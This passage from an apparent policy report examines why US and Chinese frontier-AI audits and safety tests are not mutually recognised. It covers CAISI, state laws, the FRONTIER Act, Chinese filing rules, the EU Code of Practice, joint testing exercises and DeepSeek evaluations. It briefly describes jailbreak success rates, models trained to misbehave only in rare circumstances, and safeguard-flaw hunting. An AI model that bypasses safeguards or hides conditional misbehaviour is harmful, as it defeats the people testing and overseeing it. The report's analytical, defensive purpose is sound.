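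CAISI's tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives CAISI good access to models, but it doesn't audit the companies themselves.

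CAISI's budget is small for the job. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would pay for audits of two or three companies and leave nothing for other work. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would double the budget. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million a year, and he proposed that amount in a committee amendment that he later withdrew. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre needs more money, partly because the specialists it wants can earn far more in industry.

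CAISI has problems besides money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but that nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed it. Its evaluations seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

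Its leadership has been unstable as well. One director lasted four days in April and his successor a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Both could happen, but in any case a Chinese official would have reason to treat a CAISSI finding as the White House's own position.

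CAISI also has a part in the voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, which Trump called for in an executive order of 2 June. Companies that join give the government priority access to their models. The administration has kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that the government might withhold parts for security reasons, but argued that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

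Secrecy also makes international audits difficult, because independent auditors can't check a company against criteria they haven't seen. If Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with Beijing goes ahead, American officials may have to give their Chinese counterparts information they have refused to give American civil society groups.

### State laws and the audit bill in Congress

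The first binding American rules came from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack, or escapes its developer's control.

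California developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an audit. A California developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it chooses them and their terms of work. An auditor could still use these laws, because a published framework is a set of specific promises to check, like the four claims that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on.

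Compulsory audits are so far only a proposal in Congress. The most detailed version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and undergo an audit every six months. CAISI's director would license the verifiers after finding that they are independent of the industry and that their methods are adequate.

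The draft addresses several problems that METR and Apollo have met. The developer would have to give the verifier access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on that access. If a model changed so much that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell the director. The director could read everything, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, but the public could not obtain them under freedom of information law. A developer that broke these rules would risk fines of up to $1 million a day.

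The draft's test for developers is harder to defend. A developer passes if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still reach different verdicts because one expected it to do more for medicine. A foreign government would have even more reason to disagree, since it would share the risk but might not share the benefits.

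Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains. The audit provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four other members of both parties, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out a stricter and more selective scheme than the June draft:

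- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. They would have to publish a redacted report.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.
- A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

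The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also cover foreign developers, such as a Chinese company with American customers, because it applies to anyone operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" who has trained a large enough model. Both the June draft and the bill exclude risks from lawful federal activity, which would largely exempt the US government, including the Pentagon. Chinese officials would notice that exemption in the most thorough audit regime Washington has considered.

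None of this is law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. As introduced, the bill would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The new version would override only the weaker state laws, and it would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help a stricter bill, but their majorities are too small to override a presidential veto alone.

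### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other bodies in 2023. The measures cover anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or institute develops and uses without offering them to the public. An internal model like the ones Anthropic's staff used in October would therefore fall outside the measures.

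If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the CAC before launch. The provider can do the assessment itself or commission a third party. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial branch, and the national office makes the final decision. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also putting batches of questions, many politically sensitive, directly to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. The main check is thus a government inspection of a company's own assessment, and an independent auditor is optional.

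The Chinese system is far more exact than the American one about what counts as a pass. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, sets numerical pass marks. The committee's work led to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The document also limits how much illegal material a source of training data may contain.

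The 31 risks are mostly about content. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. Most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The list does not include biological weapons. Elsewhere the document tells providers to watch for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons or malware, and to be careful with any that might deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves, but it sets no test or passing score for these dangers. A successful filing would therefore give Washington evidence that a company's chatbot avoids forbidden political speech, but little evidence about whether it could help someone culture a pathogen.

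The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies first issued in 2024 under the CAC's guidance and revised in September 2025, covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the possibility that AI could escape human control. The second version also puts more emphasis on risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and proposes grading risks by severity. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. Its list of dangers is closer than the filing test's to those in the Accord and California's statute, which makes it the better starting point for a joint standard.

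China's rules on tracing AI output are binding. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, so that investigators can trace a text or video to the service that made it. The labels help with fraud and disinformation, but would be less useful for identifying the model behind a cyberattack, since an attacker running a downloaded model can leave them out. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but leaves the details to lower-level rules.

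China splits AI supervision among several agencies. The CAC handles public services and their content, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and much of its standard-setting. The Ministry of Science and Technology helps lead on research ethics, the Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans the sector's growth. None of them answers to the commerce ministry, which runs the talks with Bessent, and the armed forces have their own chain of command. An American negotiator who wanted to know how Chinese regulators test for loss of control would probably need answers from at least two ministries that aren't in the talks.

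The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing but not their assessments. A provider that fails can't launch. If problems appear later, regulators can order corrections, suspend the service or impose penalties under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. These consequences are much firmer than any in the Accord, although they apply mainly to different dangers.

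### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European rules come closest to addressing American concerns with the legal force of Chinese rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate them. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

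The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, whether it is based in California, Hangzhou or Paris. It does not apply to AI developed solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

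The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The safety and security chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

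Signatories to the safety chapter must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before they put it on the market. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exemption may matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, so that they can keep looking for problems.

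These outsiders are evaluators, not auditors, and the Code gives them no general right to interview staff or read internal messages. Each company also decides how much systemic risk is acceptable, provided it defines its risk levels in advance and justifies them. For the biological-weapons claim, a European evaluator could confirm that the company had run serious tests and that the model stayed below the company's own risk limit. The Commission's AI Office would judge whether that limit was appropriate.

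The AI Office receives each company's framework and a safety report on each model. The public may see only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can demand further information, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers make the Commission's conclusion more valuable to a Chinese or American observer than a report by an evaluator the company chose, though it would not cover models the company never offers in Europe.

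### What an ISO certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the only rules in this comparison that both American and Chinese experts helped write. Their joint committee on AI, for which the American standards institute ANSI runs the secretariat, produced ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. China has adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. Companies in both countries can therefore already seek certification against the same requirements.

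ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its AI risks and their effects on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and improve. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why. The organisation also decides what the certificate covers. Certification normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

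The standard is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a hospital that bought its AI can earn the same certificate as the company that trained the model. Because it is so broad, the standard has no list of forbidden capabilities, no test for biological knowledge and no level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer could record that its new model gives dangerous help with pathogens, decide through the proper channels to release it, document the decision and keep its certificate.

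ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for management system certifiers so that they send auditors who understand AI and give them enough time. This makes certificates from different certifiers more comparable and gives accreditation bodies specific requirements to check certifiers against. It doesn't widen what certifiers examine. Their auditors still check whether an organisation manages its AI according to ISO/IEC 42001, and normally have no reason to query the model itself.

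A management certificate is still of some use between rivals, because it shows that a company has records, responsible staff and a procedure for correcting mistakes, all of which a deeper audit would need. The certifier reports to the company, and customers usually see only the certificate and its scope. If the certifier finds a serious failing, the company must correct it or lose the certificate. Losing it may drive away customers but does not break the law.

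### The regimes side by side

| Rules | Main dangers | Developers covered | Who checks | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | Six signatories | Internal team; external auditor or evaluator | Board committee | No penalty |
| CAISSI testing | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Five major developers, voluntarily | Government staff | Government; no published assessments since June 2026 | No fixed consequence |
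| California and New York laws | Mass-casualty weapons; serious crimes by AI; loss of control | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | The company; no compulsory audit | Public reads frameworks and model reports; state receives incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Much the same as California's | Tiers by revenue and AI spending | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the largest | Commerce Department and state attorneys general; redacted compliance audit for the public | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension |
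| Chinese filing rules | Mainly political and other unlawful content | Providers of public services in mainland China | The provider or a third party, then the CAC | Regulators; public list of filed services | No launch, or suspension and penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mass-casualty weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Models on the EU market, with strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | The company; external evaluators; the Commission | AI Office; some public summaries | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |
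| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation identifies | Any organisation that applies | A certification body | The organisation; customers see the certificate | Loss of the certificate |

CAISI's programme is a testing service and requires little of a company beyond access to its models. The other regimes all require a company to assess the risks of its AI, be able to show that assessment to somebody, monitor the system for problems once it is in use, and correct any it finds. Auditors under any of these regimes could check for a written risk assessment, a monitoring record and evidence of repairs. They would not have to agree on which risks the assessment should cover, how dangerous a model may be, or whether the auditor must be independent of the company.

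## Why an audit done in one country is not accepted in another

Governments routinely accept one another's safety tests for ordinary goods because they have agreed what to test, how to test it and who is competent to do the testing. The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any of this for frontier AI.

### How a laptop charger crosses the border

Suppose a factory in Shenzhen wants to sell laptop chargers in the United States. The main safety standard for such equipment is IEC 62368-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and both countries have adopted it with national changes. It lists dangers such as electric shock and fire and gives tests for them. In one test, a technician applies a high voltage across the insulation for a minute to see whether it holds. Technicians in Shenzhen and Ohio who follow the same instructions should get the same result.

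The factory sends its chargers to an accredited laboratory, one that an authoritative body has formally recognised as competent. Under an arrangement first signed in 2000, accreditation bodies in dozens of countries, including China and the United States, inspect one another and treat one another's accredited laboratories as equivalent to their own. One of the American bodies in the arrangement is a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the US government's AI testing centre.

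Certifiers of electrical goods have their own scheme for using each other's test results. A Chinese certifier issues a test certificate based on the laboratory's report, and the factory submits both to an American certifier such as UL Solutions. UL normally tests only the points on which American requirements differ, then lets the factory put the UL mark on its chargers. Trade officials use "conformity assessment" to mean testing, inspection and certification together, and "mutual recognition" to mean an agreement by each side to accept the other's assessments without repeating them.

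The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds both the United States and China, requires members to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. It also requires them to accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Each government decides for itself whether the assurance is equivalent, and the agreement lists national security among the legitimate reasons for a country to have its own rules. The agreement also covers only goods. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO agreement on services allows countries to recognise each other's certificates but does not press them to.

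Governments do not always accept each other's safety tests, even for chargers. In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement that included electrical safety, but the American workplace safety regulator wanted to keep approving test bodies itself, and that part of the agreement never worked. American trade officials have complained for years that exporters must repeat tests in China to obtain its compulsory safety mark. If governments withhold recognition for electrical products, they will be much slower to grant it for a report on whether an AI model can help build a weapon.

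### Different dangers, words and thresholds

The US and Chinese governments agree that a charger shouldn't electrocute its owner, but they have no comparable agreement about AI. China's filing test mostly covers political and other unlawful content, while American and European rules focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The two countries' test criteria contradict each other in places. A Chinese provider must make its model refuse certain political questions, while American government testers have named censorship as one of the risks of using Chinese models. A refusal that passes the Chinese test therefore counts as a fault in the American one, so a model can't fully satisfy both.

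The lists do overlap on weapons, because China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers them too. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the two governments may find it easiest to start with these dangers, because neither wants such abilities to spread to third parties. It describes cyberattacks as a more delicate subject, since American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure and of copying American models. The two countries do not yet use a common test for the dangers on both lists.

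Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Translators have titled TC260-003, the document behind the filing test, both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements". To an English speaker, safety suggests preventing accidents and security suggests stopping attackers, but the Chinese document covers both of these and political stability. If the two governments promised to audit companies for "AI *anquan*", a Chinese auditor could look for subversive content and an American one for help with pathogens, and both would be following the agreement as written.

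The choice between the English words "safety" and "security" is political too. Yaqi Li argues in a student prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), that "safety" implies a danger everyone shares, while "security" implies an advantage over others. In 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. The international network to which both belong did the same in December, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

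In August 2024, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They updated it in January 2026. The glossary should help an auditor read a foreign report correctly, but the two definitions of a term may still differ. According to the China Focus essay, no mechanism feeds these definitions into NIST's standards work.

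Even if both sides named the same danger, they would have to agree on what level of it is unacceptable. A charger's insulation is tested at a stated voltage, but AI audits have no comparable agreed limit. The Chinese filing test sets pass marks for content but none for weapons, and in Europe each company sets its own limit for systemic risk. The closest thing to an official American threshold comes from Trump's executive order of June 2026, which directs national security agencies, working with CAISI, to use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Asia Society Center for China Analysis explains that a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means a Chinese auditor can't apply the threshold.

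### Three joint tests, none with China

The best evidence on whether testers in different countries can get the same result comes from the network now called NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member and took part in none of the network's three published exercises.

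| Exercise | Participants | Models | Material | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual benchmark | 14 in the multilingual benchmark |
| Language tests, February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore; not the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and getting round safeguards | 10 |
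| Agent tests, July 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom; not the United States | Unnamed; two main models in each half | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

The February 2025 exercise also had a cybersecurity part.

In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to the same model. Singapore's team measured 89.9% correct answers, more than five points below the American result. The institutes met weekly, shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. After they fixed these problems, Singapore had 96.2%, the United States 96.4% and the United Kingdom 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

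Debugging could not make the reading comprehension scores match, because the teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining its instructions, and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four worked examples and got 77.5. The British team gave only basic instructions and got 73.3. If a treaty had set the danger threshold at 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test, even though no team had made a mistake.

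*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the participating institutes checked its verdicts. These human reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. They disagreed with the automated judge in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, often because the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway.

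Some disagreements came from the law rather than the software. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would misuse T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. An answer that counted as a violation elsewhere was harmless there. The Canadians advised the network to consider regional law and culture when writing its next set of questions. The Chinese and American lists of forbidden answers differ much more than those of the friendly governments in this network.

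Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, were harder to test. In the fraud and data-leak tasks, an agent passed if it behaved safely, for example by refusing to obtain a fake passport. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The two automated judges did worse than in the language tests. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A government that relied on them could conclude that a model was less safe in Mandarin than in other languages when human reviewers saw no difference. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing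 the name.

Test settings mattered less in the hacking half of the exercise. Testers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a single tool had a statistically significant effect, although raising the randomness of the answers made one model perform worse. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. So two countries can compare results despite some differences in how they run a test, but only if they choose the same test.

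Chance and errors in the puzzles also affected the scores. On about half of the puzzles in the easier set, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once could get quite a different score. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A foreign government that received only the final scores could not detect these problems.

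Testers can fix nearly all these problems with repeated runs, corrected tasks, published settings and human checks. But in the pilot, three friendly institutes had to open their code and logs to one another before they could explain a gap in their results on school mathematics. American and Chinese testers would have to share the code and logs from tests of hacking or virology.

A country that can't run a test itself has to trust whoever ran it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traces what each member did in the three exercises. The lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, translated and annotated others, and co-authored the report, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth doesn't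 explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

Both multi-country exercises included tests in Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. If the network had invited one to translate and annotate, the work Kenya did, Beijing would have had little more reason to believe the results. China has the skills and computing power to run such tests itself, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its absence. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise later than July 2025. The United States did not take part in that one, although the hacking tests used code written by CAISI, the US institute.

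### No accreditor, and doubts about independence

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have good reputations among researchers, but no official body has accredited them or anyone else as a frontier AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditors already approve firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate could be accepted abroad much as the charger's is, but it covers only how a company manages AI.

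Once Washington had an accreditor, it would need a Chinese counterpart to sign an agreement with. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis argues that in both countries the people who know most about testing models have little authority, and the agencies with authority can't test them. The centre that tests models for Washington is not a regulator, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. The 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration partly because the diplomats and White House staff who ran it had no technical institution behind them. Both governments could close this gap between expertise and authority by administrative decision, but each would first have to settle a dispute among its own agencies.

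An auditor's independence is harder to arrange. A charger factory pays its own laboratory, which causes little trouble because anyone who doubts the result can buy a charger and test it again. Nobody can repeat an AI audit that way, since it depends on information the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

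These rules would do little to reduce dependence on a government. Tsinghua University and other institutions launched China's best-known network of AI safety researchers in February 2025, and its members include two agencies with direct government ties. The China Focus essay describes Western researchers wondering whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. Chinese researchers can ask the same about Americans. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that in the international network it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Two months later, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic.

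Beijing may not see American private auditors as neutral either. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that from China's perspective an evaluation system based on US companies' closed models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies". Dong (2026) also argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that an open safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance. An auditor from a third country might satisfy both governments, but the obvious candidates, Singapore and the United Kingdom, belong to a network that includes the United States and excludes China.

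### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

A government can also test a rival country's models without asking if the developer publishes their trained parameters, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese and American government tests thus both assess political content, but by opposing standards.

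In April 2026 CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI found that it was closer to the older GPT-5, and that it was particularly weak in abstract reasoning, hacking and software development but almost level with the best American models in mathematics.

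The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, whereas an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. Any competent laboratory can download V4 and check its score on a public test, although part of CAISI's evidence came from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. But rerunning the tests wouldn't settle whether the gap is widening, because that depends on which tests one chooses and how one combines them. In CAISI's favour, it also reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, which an agency interested only in promoting American products might have left out.

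Some Chinese commentators dispute the motive for such testing more than the numbers. In September Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report urged the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The Chinese editors warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact, and that talk of "security threats" was ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China. An accurate CAISI score would not change the mind of someone who believes this.

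American politicians can discount good results. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a report on Chinese models that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer can train a model to behave well except in rare circumstances. But this concern also means that a clean result would not reassure the committee, whoever ran the test.

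China can't easily test American models without permission. The leading ones are closed, so a Chinese institute could at most send them prompts as a customer would, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Testing without permission gives Washington far more information than it gives Beijing, but Washington still learns only about DeepSeek's published model, not its internal versions or records.

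### What technical work can and can't solve

NAAIMES has started on the technical part. In July 2026 its members finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria and document every change made while refining a test. Prompts need not always be identical, because finding a model's full ability may require wording the questions differently for each model. This addresses the pilot's reading-comprehension problem, since two institutes would agree whether they were measuring typical or best performance before comparing scores.

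The guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, judgements by specialists, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. An auditor would need several of these to confirm that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, which is where two governments are most likely to differ.

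UK AISI reports that at an earlier meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members couldn't agree how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, and left open what evaluators should share. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking questions, since publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train models on the answers. The more dangerous the ability, the less of the test an evaluator can show to a foreign colleague who wants to repeat it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024.

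Dong thinks scientists from both countries should start building shared methods without waiting for their governments to trust each other. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing a model's parameters or data, and systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Such tools would make a foreign test report easier to believe, but they can't show that the test measured the right danger. Dong accepts that the choice of red lines, sources of test data and abilities to restrain will still be political.

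Unstable scores and faulty tasks are the easiest obstacles to recognition to remove, and the institutes have shown how. Creating accreditors takes only money and a decision by each government, but agreeing on the dangers requires a concession to the other side, because no measurement can settle whether a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests has passed or failed. The two governments could leave that question out and recognise each other's tests only for weapons, where their lists of dangers overlap. Even then, each would have to believe that the other's testers were free to report a bad result.

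## Foreign auditors, trade secrets and state secrets

A government that distrusts the other side's testers could ask to send its own. Auditors with more access could verify more, but they could also take more information home. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, a level 1 auditor sees little beyond a model's answers and some company statements, while the level 4 auditors that rival governments would want could examine almost everything. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and they consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential.

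### What a rival could learn

The most valuable item is the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with two trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Training methods take up even less space. A method that makes training cheaper may fit in a sentence, and an auditor who reads it will still know it after the audit. Anthropic gave a similar reason for cutting evidence from METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, even though METR is an American nonprofit that already works in Anthropic's offices.

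An auditor who finds a way past a model's safeguards has a working attack until the company fixes the flaw. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes British government researchers looking for such flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards so that the companies can strengthen them. A Chinese state laboratory might do the work just as well, but Anthropic couldn't know whether the laboratory had reported every flaw it found.

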